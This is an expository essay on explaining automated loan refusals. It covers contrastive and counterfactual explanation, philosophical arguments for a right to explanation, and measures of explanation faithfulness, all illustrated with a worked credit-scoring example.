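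The explanation of the loan decision depends heavily on the contrast. Suppose the applicant asks, "Why did you refuse me and not my neighbour?" The neighbour also has high utilisation, a missed payment and many inquiries, but has borrowed for fifteen years. Without the 4 joint points, the neighbour scores −2.5 and gets the loan. The applicant's short history explains the difference, but her missed payment does not, because the neighbour has one too. Lewis makes the same point about his trip to Melbourne in 1979. He went there rather than to Oxford or Uppsala because a Melbourne university invited him. His liking for good company and plenty of trains helped to cause the trip, but it doesn't explain why he chose Melbourne, because it would also have helped to cause a trip to the other places.

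Now suppose she asks, "Why now and not last year?" Last year she had the same short history and high utilisation, but no missed payment and few inquiries, so she would have scored −4 and got the loan. The answer to this question is the missed payment and the inquiries, and her short history is irrelevant.

That answer also shows a weakness in simple what-if tests. The missed payment and the inquiries were each enough on their own to get her refused. Removing only the missed payment raises her score from −4 to −1, and removing only the inquiries raises it to −1.5, so she would still be refused in both cases. Testing each factor by asking whether the loan would have been approved without it would therefore wrongly rule out both as causes. Woodward's 1997 paper deals with general patterns rather than single events partly to avoid cases like this.

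"Why did you refuse me rather than approve me?" is the broadest of the three questions. A full answer has to mention the cut-off and all four features. But several versions of her would have been approved, and the question doesn't specify which one she should compare herself with.

American refusal notices come closer to answering the question about the neighbour. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) points out that the official commentary on Regulation B suggests two ways to find the principal reasons, and both compare the applicant with other people. The lender can look for the factors on which she fell furthest below the average of all applicants, or below the average of those who only just passed. Neither comparison shows what would have got her approved.

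Van Fraassen judges an answer by how likely it is to be true, how far it favours the outcome being explained over the alternatives, and whether a rival answer makes it irrelevant. "People from your district are often refused" might be true and make a refusal more likely. But if the district matters only because more people there have short histories, the applicant's own short history is the better answer and makes the district irrelevant.

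### Could anything count as relevant?

Van Fraassen leaves the relevance relation to the context. Kitcher and Salmon (1987), in *Van Fraassen on Explanation*, objected that this leads to an "anything goes" theory of explanation. Lloyd and Anderson (1993), in *Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation*, recount Kitcher and Salmon's main example, the date of President Kennedy's death. The topic is that Kennedy died on 22 November 1963, the contrast-class is the other days of that year, and the relevance relation is astral influence. A true statement about the positions of the planets then counts as a relevant answer. With the same freedom, a lender could count "Because we are committed to responsible lending" as a relevant answer about its decision.

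Lloyd and Anderson reply that, in van Fraassen's theory, accepted science first rules out irrelevant factors, such as astrological ones, and the questioner's interests then select among those that remain. Cani (2016), in *The Pragmatics of explanation*, also thinks the objection misunderstands the role of context. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy grants that this answer is plausible but finds it deflating, because current science then largely determines what counts as an explanation. Van Fraassen's theory gives little guidance when scientists agree that a model is true but disagree about whether it explains anything.

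The law can restrict relevance in a similar way. An explanation can draw only on what the lender's system did, and the purpose of the right determines which of those facts are relevant. If the right exists so that the applicant can contest the refusal, the relevant facts are those that would give her grounds to do so if they were wrong or improperly used. The explanation must therefore include the missed payment but can omit the commitment to responsible lending. The Court of Justice reasoned in much the same way when it used the right to contest a decision to determine what an explanation must contain.

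This reply depends on agreement about the explanation's purpose. Barocas and colleagues quote a legislative history according to which American refusal notices are mainly meant to educate consumers. An applicant who wants to qualify next time needs to hear about her card balance first, even if she has no reason to contest it. The law can rule out empty answers, but when it has two purposes, it leaves two standards for deciding what is relevant.

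### Counterfactual explanation as a calculation

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, turned what-if questions into something a computer can answer. Two of them had argued earlier that year that the GDPR contains no right to explanation, and the paper proposed counterfactuals as explanations that deployers could provide anyway. In its exact form, a counterfactual explanation is a statement that the model gave this result because certain features had certain values, and that it would have given a different result if those features had had certain other values and everything else had stayed the same.

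To find such a statement, the method keeps the trained model *f* fixed and searches for an altered file *x′* that is as close as possible to the real file *x* but produces a target result *y′*. It looks for the *x′* that minimises

λ( *f*(*x′*) − *y′* )² + *d*(*x*, *x′*)

The first term is large when the altered file misses the target, and the second is large when the altered file is far from the real one. λ sets the balance between them. The procedure keeps raising λ and searching again until the result is close enough to the target. Searches from different random starting points can produce different counterfactuals for the same decision.

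Everything then depends on what "close" means. Wachter and colleagues suggest adding up the changes in all the features, after dividing each change by a measure of how much people normally vary:

*d*(*x*, *x′*) = Σ |*x*ₖ − *x′*ₖ| / MADₖ

Here *k* stands for each feature in turn, and MADₖ is the median absolute deviation, the median distance between people's values for feature *k* and the middle value. A change therefore counts for little in a feature that varies widely. Adding absolute differences rather than squared ones tends to produce solutions that change only a few features and so are easier to put into a sentence.

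They tested the method on a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance-exam score. For each student, they looked for changes to these inputs that would have produced an average prediction. One student had a grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3. With a plain squared distance, the search proposed a grade average of 8.4, far beyond any real one. With the distance above, it left the grade average unchanged and proposed an exam score of 34.9. Both searches used the same model and student, so the difference came entirely from the definition of distance.

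The test also showed that the model used race. In the five examples, the counterfactuals for the two black students changed their race to white as well as raising their exam scores. The counterfactuals for the three white students didn't mention race, although the same model had scored them. If a recipient's counterfactual leaves out a feature, she therefore can't infer that the feature was irrelevant.

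In the loan illustration, the target is any score of −2 or lower:

| Change to the file | New score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Low utilisation | −2.5 | Approve |
| Long history | −2.5 | Approve |
| No missed payment | −1.5 | Refuse |
| Few recent inquiries | −1 | Refuse |
| No missed payment and few recent inquiries | −4 | Approve |

Three different changes would each lead to approval from the same model, and none includes an unnecessary part. The lender can't use the suggested distance to choose the closest, because the formula divides by each feature's median absolute deviation, which is zero for a yes-or-no feature when most people share the same value. The lender has to weight the changes some other way. Low utilisation and a long history are equally close if every change has the same weight, but low utilisation is closest if changes are weighted by how long they take.

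Wachter and colleagues accept that there are many counterfactuals and recommend giving people several. They also admit that the method treats features as independent and doesn't model how one affects another in real life. They defend this for people checking their data, because a recording error can change one entry without changing the others. If the applicant suspects that the missed payment is a mistake, she can see from the table that correcting it would help but wouldn't be enough.

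Proponents of counterfactuals acknowledge that they "do not attempt to convey the logic involved". This gives lenders another reason to be careful with the Court of Justice's hint about varying the data.

### What the advice takes for granted

A counterfactual looks like advice, and Barocas and colleagues identify four assumptions behind the belief that people can use it.

One assumption is that changing a feature corresponds to something a person can do. The paper's example is a lender that looks at income and length of employment. An applicant who is told she needs a higher income might change jobs to get it, which would reset her length of employment and lead the lender to refuse her again. If she had waited for a pay rise instead, her length of employment would also have increased, and a smaller rise would have been enough. She wouldn't learn either of these things from a letter that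 mentions only income.

Another assumption is that the training data can show how much of one feature is equivalent to a given amount of another. One lender's data might make a year in a job equivalent to $5,000 of income, and a competitor's might make it equivalent to $10,000, so the two lenders could give the same person different explanations. Neither figure measures how hard either change would be for that person. Most people can't double a down payment, but some could arrange it with a phone call. Cardiff University's *AI regulation and the right to meaningful explanation. Pt 2* (2024) refers to finding the "ideal point of intervention" and notes that this depends on the person.

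The advice also ignores the rest of a person's life. Someone who needs a new job for its health insurance won't stay in her current one to improve her chances of getting credit. To tailor its advice, the lender would have to know about her health, family and plans. Barocas and colleagues call this a paradox, since the lender would have to invade her privacy to respect her autonomy.

The last assumption is about the model. It has to stay the same for long enough that the counterfactual still holds when someone acts on it. Doing more of what the advice recommends also has to consistently improve the person's chances. If a model favours people with two to four years in a job over those with five or more, an applicant advised to stay in a job longer could stay too long and end up worse off. Finally, the outcome has to be a simple yes or no, but lenders also set interest rates, and advice on how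 to qualify for an expensive loan may not help someone get a cheap one.

These objections apply more to counterfactuals as advice than as explanations. Low utilisation would have changed the decision, whether or not the applicant can achieve it. Barocas and colleagues point out that the features a person can't change may be the most important to disclose, because they can reveal discrimination. A search for easy changes tends to leave them out.

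### What a right to explanation is a right to

If a question has several true answers, a right to "an explanation" doesn't specify which of them a person can demand. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, argues that neither "meaningful information" nor "an answer to a why-question" is specific enough. Telling a person only that an opaque system made the decision is meaningful and, in a sense, answers the question, but it is useless for most purposes.

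Taylor starts from the reasons people want explanations, which are to judge whether a decision was fair, to keep some control over their own lives, and to judge whether a system harms society. To serve these goals, an explanation has to identify something that made a difference to the decision, at the level of detail the person's goal requires.

Sometimes no counterfactual explains enough. In Taylor's example, a lender refuses a mortgage and truthfully cites the applicant's lack of a long loan history. A long history might count because it shows that someone handles credit responsibly, or only because it goes with being well off. The counterfactual is the same in both cases, but relying on wealth is arguably less fair. To tell the cases apart, the applicant needs what Taylor calls a reason explanation, which gives the motives behind an action.

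Taylor then doubts that people have a right to all this. For there to be a right, the case for explanations must be strong enough to justify the burden of providing them. In the most complex systems, it is unclear whether anyone can reliably identify what made the difference to a decision. A machine may have no more reasons for its decisions than a cloud has for raining. Full explanations would also require far more openness than anyone ever asked of bank managers. Taylor recommends evaluating the outcomes of automated decisions instead. If a system consistently favours the rich, that is reason enough to act, however it reaches its decisions.

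Complexity is less of a concern for a loan than Taylor's general statement suggests. A lender can run altered files through its own model and record what changes, however complex the model is. The difficulty is choosing among the results. The burden is also not entirely new in lending, since the American commentary on how to derive reasons from a credit score dates from 1985.

The point about reasons is harder to answer. A lender does have reasons for its cut-off and for the data it collects, and Taylor accepts that a system may reflect the reasons of the company that uses it. Taylor objects that companies keep those reasons to themselves, but a legal duty to explain could change that. The weight on a short history is different because the training procedure set it, and the lender may not know whether the history works as a sign of responsibility or of wealth. Finding out would take a study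 of many borrowers. Wachter and colleagues likewise expect large-scale statistics to uncover systematic bias better than explanations of single decisions do.

However, a focus on outcomes can't replace explanations for the individual, and Taylor concedes that it is unclear how well it would protect a person's autonomy. An audit might find that a lender treats rich and poor applicants alike, even though one refused applicant's file wrongly lists a missed payment.

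## Why an explanation is owed, and whether it must justify

An explanation would clearly be useful to a refused applicant whose file wrongly lists a missed payment. But that doesn't mean the lender owes her one, and an applicant with a correct file may want an explanation just as much. Philosophers have tried to say why a lender must explain its decisions, and the reason affects what the explanation must contain. For example, an explanation that helps an applicant plan her finances may not help the public judge the lender.

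### What people need to speak up for themselves

*The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2022) begins with Kafka's *The Trial*, in which the authorities arrest and execute a man without ever telling him the charge. In a real case, Washington, D.C. introduced a model called IMPACT in 2009 to score its teachers, and used the scores to help decide whom to fire. The model was complex and proprietary, and the teachers couldn't find anyone to explain the firings.

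Vredenburgh's term for what they lacked is "informed self-advocacy". It covers having a say when an institution makes its rules, adjusting one's behaviour to those rules, and holding decision-makers to account for mistakes and unfairness. The argument from there to a right has four premises:

1. A right restricts what decision-makers may do. The restriction has to protect an important and widespread interest from a standing threat, do so better than the alternatives, and come at a cost that nobody could reasonably reject.
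2. Informed self-advocacy is such an interest in hierarchical institutions that people can't realistically avoid, because these institutions are neither fair nor legitimate without it.
3. Complex rules and opaque algorithms threaten this interest, and explanations protect it better than other information does.
4. Decision-makers can provide the explanations at a tolerable cost.

The second premise covers private lenders as well as governments. An institution counts as unavoidable if it distributes goods that matter for justice, and credit can be one of them, for example when poorer people need it to pay for an education.

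The third premise is easier to doubt, because evidence of wrongdoing can sometimes substitute for an explanation. In 2012 and 2013, several employers rejected Kyle Behm for low-skilled jobs after personality tests. None of them gave him an explanation, but a friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a federal discrimination complaint. Vredenburgh replies that most people in Behm's position don't have a lawyer for a father. Someone who learns that an employer rejected her over her credit score is unlikely to know that the employer used it to judge her trustworthiness, or that it is a doubtful measure of trustworthiness. Until she hears the employer's reason for using the score, she can't tell what to object to.

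Vredenburgh concludes that people need two kinds of explanation. A normative explanation states the rule and the main reasons for it, so that people can criticise the rule or show that someone has misapplied it. A causal explanation tells them what generally brings about the result the rule rewards. For the refused applicant, the normative part might be, "We refuse anyone whose estimated risk of default is above 12%, and we count missed payments because borrowers who miss one default more often." The causal part would describe what helps borrowers repay. A counterfactual explanation may not tell her this, because a change that alters the model's output may not make her more likely to repay.

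Neither part reconstructs the individual decision. Vredenburgh thinks people can usually do without such a reconstruction, and gives the example of Robodebt, an Australian scheme that sent people demands to repay welfare benefits. It spread each person's yearly income evenly over the year, so it counted seasonal workers as earning in weeks when they had no work. Once campaigners publicised the method, people could correct mistaken demands without knowing how the system had processed their own files.

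General explanations also keep the burden of explaining low, as the fourth premise requires. But a simple explanation may have too little detail to be useful, while one that fits each person's circumstances would force the lender to collect far more data about them. Vredenburgh suggests giving people a general description of the rules and free help from experts in applying it, as caseworkers do in welfare systems. An expert who sees many refusals can also notice patterns that no single applicant could.

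This allows a lender to decide with a complex model and explain with simpler rules, which can mislead applicants. In the loan illustration, the rule "a short credit history counts against you" would be wrong for an applicant with low card utilisation, since a short history adds nothing to her score. Vredenburgh accepts that simplified rules can create a false sense of understanding. When a high-stakes decision imposes a harm or withholds something people have a claim to, she rules out opaque procedures that prevent them from learning how to comply.

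Cordasco and colleagues doubt that self-advocacy can support a general right to an explanation. They argue that an explanation helps people advocate for themselves only if it is true and open to independent checking. When decision-makers have to discover the criteria for a good decision as they go, those two conditions conflict with accuracy, so a duty to explain fully would make the decisions worse. They think legality, fairness or trust can still justify the duty in particular settings. The objection seems stronger for hiring than for lending, because employers often work out what they want as they meet candidates, while lenders know from the start that they want repayment.

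### Reasons to plan with

Some philosophers ground the right in agency instead, meaning a person's ability to make plans and act on her own reasons. They start from the fact that nobody can choose between options without knowing something about them. Suppose the refused applicant wanted to buy a van for her business. She has to decide whether to wait, apply elsewhere or give up, and she can only guess if she doesn't know why the lender refused. Her ignorance doesn't by itself give her a claim against anyone, since everybody lacks some useful knowledge. The claim arises when the knowledge matters to something central in her life and a particular person or organisation is responsible for providing it. Both conditions hold for the applicant and her lender.

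This argument applies to human decisions too. A bank manager who refuses the loan without explanation leaves the applicant as unable to plan as a computer would. It therefore seems odd that the GDPR gives people information about the "logic involved" only when a decision is solely automated. The best defence of the rule is that, in practice, algorithms are more likely than people to leave someone with no idea what happened.

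The argument also requires what Taylor calls a reason explanation, which the model's arithmetic doesn't provide. The lender has to say why it treats a missed payment as grounds for caution. Supporters compare failing to give these reasons to lying. Someone who agrees to a deal because of a lie hasn't really chosen that deal, and someone who receives a technical printout instead of reasons is also in a poor position to choose what to do next. But the lender may have no such reasons for a weight that the training procedure set.

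### Explanations for the public

Both arguments concern what a lender owes the applicant. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, Lazar argues that powerful people and organisations owe explanations mainly to the political community.

Lazar defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, choices and attitudes when they can't do the same in return. Good results aren't normally enough to make using it permissible. Those who hold power must also use it legitimately, by following proper procedures and answering for their failures, and they must have authority, which Lazar traces to authorisation by the people subject to it. He argues that secrecy rules out both. Citizens can't hold anyone to a rule if they can't tell whether anyone has broken it, and authorising someone to act in secret is like consenting without knowing to what. Citizens therefore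 need explanations so that they can find out whether the powerful meet these conditions.

Lazar illustrates the point about authority with a town whose computer secretly appoints 1,000 litter constables at random and keeps no record. A stranger then orders a resident to pick up some litter. The stranger may be a constable but cannot prove it, and Lazar doubts that the order gives anyone a reason to obey.

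The public needs different information from the applicant. Citizens need to know which rules a system applies, what data its developers used, whether it treats similar people alike, who is responsible for it and who authorised them, but few need to know why one person was refused a loan. Lazar also uses Robodebt as an example, but he focuses on the government having no right to apply the averaging rule in the first place. He also wants explanations to show how robust the results are. If two models predict defaults equally well and only one would refuse the applicant, her refusal depends on an engineer's arbitrary choice between them, which even a perfect account of the chosen model might not reveal.

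Organisations must be able to provide all this on request, in a form that a reasonably competent citizen could follow, but they don't have to send it to everyone. If publishing the details would let people game the system, the public's representatives can receive them instead.

Lazar's argument is strongest for governments. A lender operates with the public's permission but doesn't act in its name, and Lazar accepts that the procedural requirements may not apply to ordinary market power. He also holds that people's consent to a company's terms counts only if they had a reasonable alternative, so his argument would apply more strongly to a credit agency whose scores nearly every lender uses than to one lender among many.

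### Whether accuracy is enough

Krishnan (2020), in *Against Interpretability*, challenges the common belief that machine learning has an important black-box problem. People want to understand models to achieve other goals, such as making justified decisions or preventing discrimination, and she argues that they can do this in other ways. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need!*, sets out her reasoning. A decision-maker is justified in relying on a method that is reliable enough, even without knowing how it works. Auditors can detect discrimination by comparing results across groups, and developers can then correct a biased model without making it interpretable.

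Buijsman also reports Alex London's argument that doctors have often used treatments without a theory of why they work, and that choosing a less accurate system because it is easier to explain would leave some patients undiagnosed. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, likewise argue that a general right to one is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted.

Krishnan is probably right that when a complaint is about a pattern, such as discrimination, it is better to examine the results. Buijsman replies that an accurate model doesn't guarantee accurate decisions when people have to work with it. In an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, participants tried to spot deceptive hotel reviews. They were right 55.5% of the time on their own and 53.9% of the time with advice from an AI system that was right 86% of the time. When they disagreed with the system, they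 mostly kept their own answer. Dell'Acqua found the opposite problem among 181 professional recruiters. Those who had a system with 85% accuracy put in less effort and made worse choices than those who had one with 75% accuracy.

These experiments show that people can waste good advice, but not that explanations would prevent it. Buijsman concedes that today's explanations typically don't achieve this. He would instead limit AI to supporting roles in which staff can explain the final decision without referring to the model. His point about human oversight doesn't apply to a fully automated refusal, because no member of staff is involved in the decision. But he does weaken the sceptics' case by citing several studies that found no clear trade-off between accuracy and explainability.

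Lazar thinks medicine is a special case. Researchers can test a treatment in controlled trials, and patients have good reason to trust doctors who want them to recover. Both conditions are weaker in lending. A lender never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid, so it can check its accuracy only for the people it approved. It can also profit from a cautious rule that turns away many reliable borrowers.

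### Górski's case for legal reasons

A lender can describe exactly how its model scored an applicant without giving any reason to think that refusing the loan was right. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, thinks that technical explanations usually describe the process without justifying the decision. He borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between the context of discovery, which is how someone reaches a conclusion, and the context of justification, which is the case they make for it. A chemist might think of a molecule's structure in a dream, but would defend it with measurements. Judges have hunches and moods too, but nobody expects a judgment to describe them or the judge's brain activity.

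According to Górski, explanation tools describe how a decision was reached. Developers can use feature weights to look for faults, but borrowers can't do much with them. A lender that sends them out complies with the law on paper but leaves the borrower no better off, which he calls a "regulatory fiction". He argues that the right to explanation has to include a legal justification, with the facts of the case, the relevant legal and contractual provisions, and an argument connecting them to the decision. He compares credit scores with expert evidence. Polish courts rarely depart from an expert's opinion, but they can't justify a judgment just by saying that the expert has decided, and he thinks a bank shouldn't be able to justify a decision just by citing the score.

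Lenders in the EU can cite the consumer credit directive, which requires them to use relevant and accurate information about a person's finances, and only as much as is necessary and proportionate to the loan. A lender would therefore have to explain why a missed payment is relevant. The applicant could answer that she missed one phone bill six years ago, and that it has little bearing on a small loan today. She would be unlikely to think of that argument if the letter listed only "Missed payment: 3".

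In *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, Kolářová and Schmude (2025) also criticise explanations that only describe a system. But the evidence that technical explanations are useless to borrowers is weaker than Górski suggests. In his own earlier studies, lawyers didn't know what to make of the raw output of these tools. That could be a reason to put the output into ordinary language rather than add law to it. For example, "Your missed payment counted most" comes from a technical method, and most people can understand it.

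### The standard for human officials

Public officials already have to give reasons for their decisions. *What's in the Box?* (2021), a chapter by two legal scholars and a computer scientist in Copenhagen, argues that automated public decisions should meet the same standard as human ones. It reviews the rules in Denmark, Germany, France, the United Kingdom and European law.

Its main example is a Danish parent who cares for an ill child at home and asks the municipality to compensate for lost earnings. If the municipality refuses because the illness isn't "serious" under the statute, it has to refer to the illness, say what would qualify and explain the difference. It doesn't have to describe what went on in the caseworker's brain, and the Copenhagen scholars see no need for it to describe an algorithm's mathematics either.

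To maintain the standard, they propose an "administrative Turing test", named after Alan Turing's test for machine intelligence. A caseworker and an algorithm each draft a decision on the same case. A senior official chooses the more convincing draft without knowing which is which, and finalises it. The algorithm then learns from the final version.

If people can meet the standard without revealing how their minds work, it may seem unfair to expect more of machines. John Zerilli and co-authors raised this possible double standard in 2019. People often don't know why they decided something, and the reasons they give may be rationalisations. Lazar answers that an institution can explain a decision without knowing anyone's private thoughts, by showing what procedure it followed, what evidence it used and whether it treated similar cases alike. He thinks organisations could do the same for algorithms.

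There are also good reasons to treat human and automated decisions differently. Wasserman Rozen, Gilad-Bachrach and Elkin-Koren (2023) observe in *Lost in Translation* that a duty to give reasons puts social pressure on human decision-makers, who then make better decisions. The duty has no such effect on a model. It might still affect the people who build or buy the model, but only if an explanation could expose a bad choice.

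A lender can also explain a model's decisions more easily than a loan officer's, because it can test the model on altered files. Vredenburgh argues that since algorithms are easier to explain, the requirements for them should be at least as strict as they are for people. A stricter requirement isn't unfair if the lender can easily meet it.

### The same letter from two lenders

A justification can be convincing even if it played no part in the decision. Suppose the refused applicant applies to two lenders, both of which refuse anyone who scores above −2. Lender A uses the model from the loan illustration. Lender B's model doesn't use missed payments or inquiries, but adds 4 points for the district she lives in.

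| | Lender A | Lender B |
|---|---|---|
| Reference applicant | −8 | −8 |
| Short history together with high utilisation | +4 | +4 |
| Missed payment | +3 | 0 |
| Many recent inquiries | +2.5 | 0 |
| District | 0 | +4 |
| Her score | 1.5 (refuse) | 0 (refuse) |
| Without the missed payment and inquiries | −4 (approve) | 0 (refuse) |
| In another district | 1.5 (refuse) | −4 (approve) |

Both lenders send her the same letter: "You have missed a payment and recently made many applications for credit. The law allows us to consider these facts because they are relevant to whether you can repay. They are good grounds for refusing this loan." The letter is true and is an equally good justification from either lender. But if she gets the missed payment corrected and stops applying for credit, Lender A will approve her and Lender B will refuse her again. She also won't learn that Lender B counted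 her district, which may be the fact most worth contesting, since a district can stand in for race or income.

A defender of justifications could say that a decision with good enough reasons wrongs nobody, however it was made. This is plausible for the Danish parent. If the statute doesn't cover the child's illness, the parent has no claim to the money, and any correct procedure would have led to the same refusal. But no law requires Lender B to refuse people with a missed payment and many inquiries, and it lends to people with exactly the applicant's record who live elsewhere. The letter gives grounds on which a lender could have refused her, but Lender B didn't use them.

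Most of the arguments for a duty to explain also count against the letter. Vredenburgh notes that false explanations are useless or harmful to people who act on them, and on the agency view, misleading her in this way is close to lying. Lazar distinguishes a "mere justification", which shows only that an act was permissible, from an explanation of how it came about, and argues that a mere justification can't show that anyone used power legitimately. *What's in the Box?* notes that Danish law requires the stated reasons to be truthful, so the letter would fail the human standard as well. It would also fail the Court of Justice's requirement to explain the procedure and principles "actually applied".

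The applicant can't tell from the letter which kind of lender she is dealing with. Someone who saw many of Lender B's decisions could tell, because people with the same record in other districts would have been given loans. This is an argument for Vredenburgh's free experts. The administrative Turing test wouldn't help, because it favors the more convincing draft, and this letter is convincing. The draft's reasons become the real grounds for the decision if the senior official thinks the case through and accepts them, but they may be nobody's grounds if the official only signs the draft.

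Language models make such letters easy to write. Górski accepts that these models can produce "seemingly convincing" justifications and sometimes present false information as fact. He hopes to support them with logical rules that capture expert knowledge of how the scoring system works. These rules would protect the applicant only if they matched the scoring model. If Lender B's rules came from a policy document that mentions missed payments but not districts, the applicant would get the same letter.

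If lenders had to state causes but not justify them, Lender B could truthfully write, "Your district added 4 points to your score," and the applicant still wouldn't know why the lender thinks it is entitled to count her district. The lender should have to identify what produced the refusal and then justify relying on it. Lender A could keep most of its letter and add her short history and card utilisation. Lender B would have to justify using her district, and it might not be able to.

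## When an explanation is faithful to the model

Lender B's letter to the refused applicant was true but unfaithful, because it misrepresented what the model had done with her file. The same letter from Lender A was partly faithful, because it named two features that had counted but left out two others. Anyone who wants to require faithfulness therefore needs a way to measure it.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and correctness

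Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation. They imagine a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a plausible reason unrelated to how the model made the prediction. The judge would assume the model had used that reason. They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome.

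They argue that asking people to rate explanations therefore can't measure faithfulness, because someone who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. Checking whether explanations help people make better decisions doesn't work either. Suppose a system highlights random ordinary words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights have no connection with how the system reached any answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that a language model's self-explanation can likewise be persuasive without being faithful.

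A faithful explanation isn't necessarily intelligible. The complete scoring formula is a perfectly faithful explanation of the refusal, but most applicants couldn't understand it. Shorter explanations leave something out, so Jacovi and Goldberg expect that no readable explanation of a complex model will ever be strictly faithful. They would instead ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for its use.

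A faithful explanation can also describe a bad decision. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, contrast faithfulness with reliability, which is how well a model's predictions match what happens in the world. A lender can check reliability by comparing predicted defaults with actual ones, and faithfulness by running altered files through the model. Neither check can replace the other. If an applicant's file wrongly lists a missed payment, "the missed payment added 3 points" faithfully explains a decision based on a mistake, and it is also the sentence most likely to help her find that mistake.

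Oh and Jin are mainly concerned with scientists who explain a model in the hope of learning about what it predicts. They argue that even a perfectly reliable model with a perfectly faithful explanation wouldn't show how the world works, because neither reliability nor faithfulness is tested against the world's causes. In lending, missed payments might predict default only because losing a job tends to lead to both. A faithful explanation of a refused loan would still cite the missed payments. That doesn't make the refusal wrong, since a lender wants to predict default and needn't know what causes it.

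Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, make a related distinction between the points a credit model gives a factor, which a refusal notice has to report, and the information that factor adds about default. Card utilisation may add little information once a lender knows someone's payment history and recent inquiries, even if the model gives it a large number of points.

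### Three ways to measure faithfulness

Researchers usually test faithfulness by altering the input and recording how the model's score changes. Let *x* be the applicant's file and *s*(*x*) her score, where a higher score more strongly supports refusal. "Resetting" a feature means replacing the applicant's value with the reference applicant's.

Infidelity is a measure for feature attributions:

infidelity = E[ ( Σ φₖ*I*ₖ − ( *s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* − *I*) ) )² ]

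Here φₖ is the share the attribution gives to feature *k*, *I* is a change to the file, drawn at random from a chosen range, and E is the average over those changes. The attribution implies that the change will lower the score by Σ φₖ*I*ₖ. The score actually falls by *s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* − *I*). Infidelity is the average squared gap between the two, so lower is better.

The attribution in the loan illustration gave 2 points each to short history and high utilisation, 3 to the missed payment and 2.5 to the inquiries. Suppose we reset one feature at a time. The attribution implies that resetting either history or utilisation would take 2 points off the score, but each reset takes off 4. The other two shares are correct. Infidelity, here the mean squared error over the four resets, is therefore (2² + 2² + 0 + 0) / 4 = 2. An attribution of 4, 4, 3 and 2.5 would have an infidelity of 0.

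Now suppose the only change is to reset all four features together. The original shares add up to 9.5, which is how far the score falls, so their infidelity is 0. The rival shares add up to 13.5, which is 4 points too many, so their infidelity is 16. The ranking of the two attributions has reversed, although the model is the same.

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness are measures for a list of reasons, *R*:

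sufficiency = *s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* with only *R*)

comprehensiveness = *s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* without *R*)

To measure sufficiency, the tester keeps the listed features and resets the rest. A low figure is good, because the listed features nearly produce the score by themselves. To measure comprehensiveness, the tester resets the listed features and keeps the rest. A high figure is good, because the score falls sharply without the listed features.

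If the lender can give only two reasons, it has these options:

| Reasons given | Score with only these | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Score without these | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payment, inquiries | −2.5 | 4 | −4 | 5.5 |
| Short history, high utilisation | −4 | 5.5 | −2.5 | 4 |
| High utilisation, missed payment | −5 | 6.5 | −5.5 | 7 |
| High utilisation, inquiries | −5.5 | 7 | −5 | 6.5 |

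Replacing high utilisation with short history in either of the last two rows gives the same figures. The missed payment and the inquiries are the best pair on sufficiency, but high utilisation and the missed payment score higher on comprehensiveness, at 7 against 5.5.

The table uses log-odds, although the original definitions of the two measures use probabilities. With probabilities, the ranking would be the same, but the two comprehensiveness figures would be almost equal, at 0.81 and 0.80, because resetting either pair takes the risk from 82% to below 2%.

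Some measures are too easy to pass. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists one that tests only whether the shares add up to the total difference in score. Any method that forces them to add up passes, and so would an attribution that gave all 9.5 points to the inquiries.

### A common form for the measures

Shanklin and colleagues show that many measures of faithfulness have the same structure. They write it as a functional, a formula that takes a whole function (here the model's score) and returns a single number:

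Faith(*e*; *x*, *s*) = 𝒜[ ℓ(ω; *s*) ], with ω drawn from ν

The explanation is *e*. The symbol ν stands for the comparisons, meaning the altered files that the tester sets against the real one, and ω is one of them. The assessment, ℓ, states what response from the model counts in the explanation's favour. The aggregation rule, 𝒜, combines the assessments into one figure. Shanklin and colleagues rewrote eight published measures in this form, including these five:

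| Measure | Comparisons | Assessment | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Random changes from a chosen range | The change in score is close to what the attribution implies | Average |
| Faithfulness correlation | Random groups of features, all the same size, reset to a baseline | Groups with larger shares produce larger falls in score | Correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | The listed features removed | The score falls a long way | One comparison |
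| Sufficiency | Everything except the listed features removed | The score stays high | One comparison |
| Prediction gap on unimportant features | Random changes to the features ranked lowest | The score hardly moves in either direction | Average |

Two conditions keep the parts separate. The tester must choose the altered files without first seeing how the model scores them, and the assessment may use only the scores of the real file and the altered one. The rewritten measure must also rank every pair of explanations in the same order as the original. The form doesn't cover tests that change the model itself, such as removing features and retraining it.

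An auditor with two conflicting results can use the table to find how they differ. In the loan illustration, the two infidelity results differ only in their comparisons. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency differ both in their comparisons and in what counts as a good score.

### Why the measures disagree

Shanklin and colleagues think measures of faithfulness disagree mainly because they rest on an incomplete requirement. In their view, everyone agrees that a faithful explanation must be accurate about the model's behaviour, but people who design measures complete this requirement in different ways. They consider this a bigger problem than people having different concepts in mind, as often happens with fairness, or using imperfect instruments to measure a concept they agree on.

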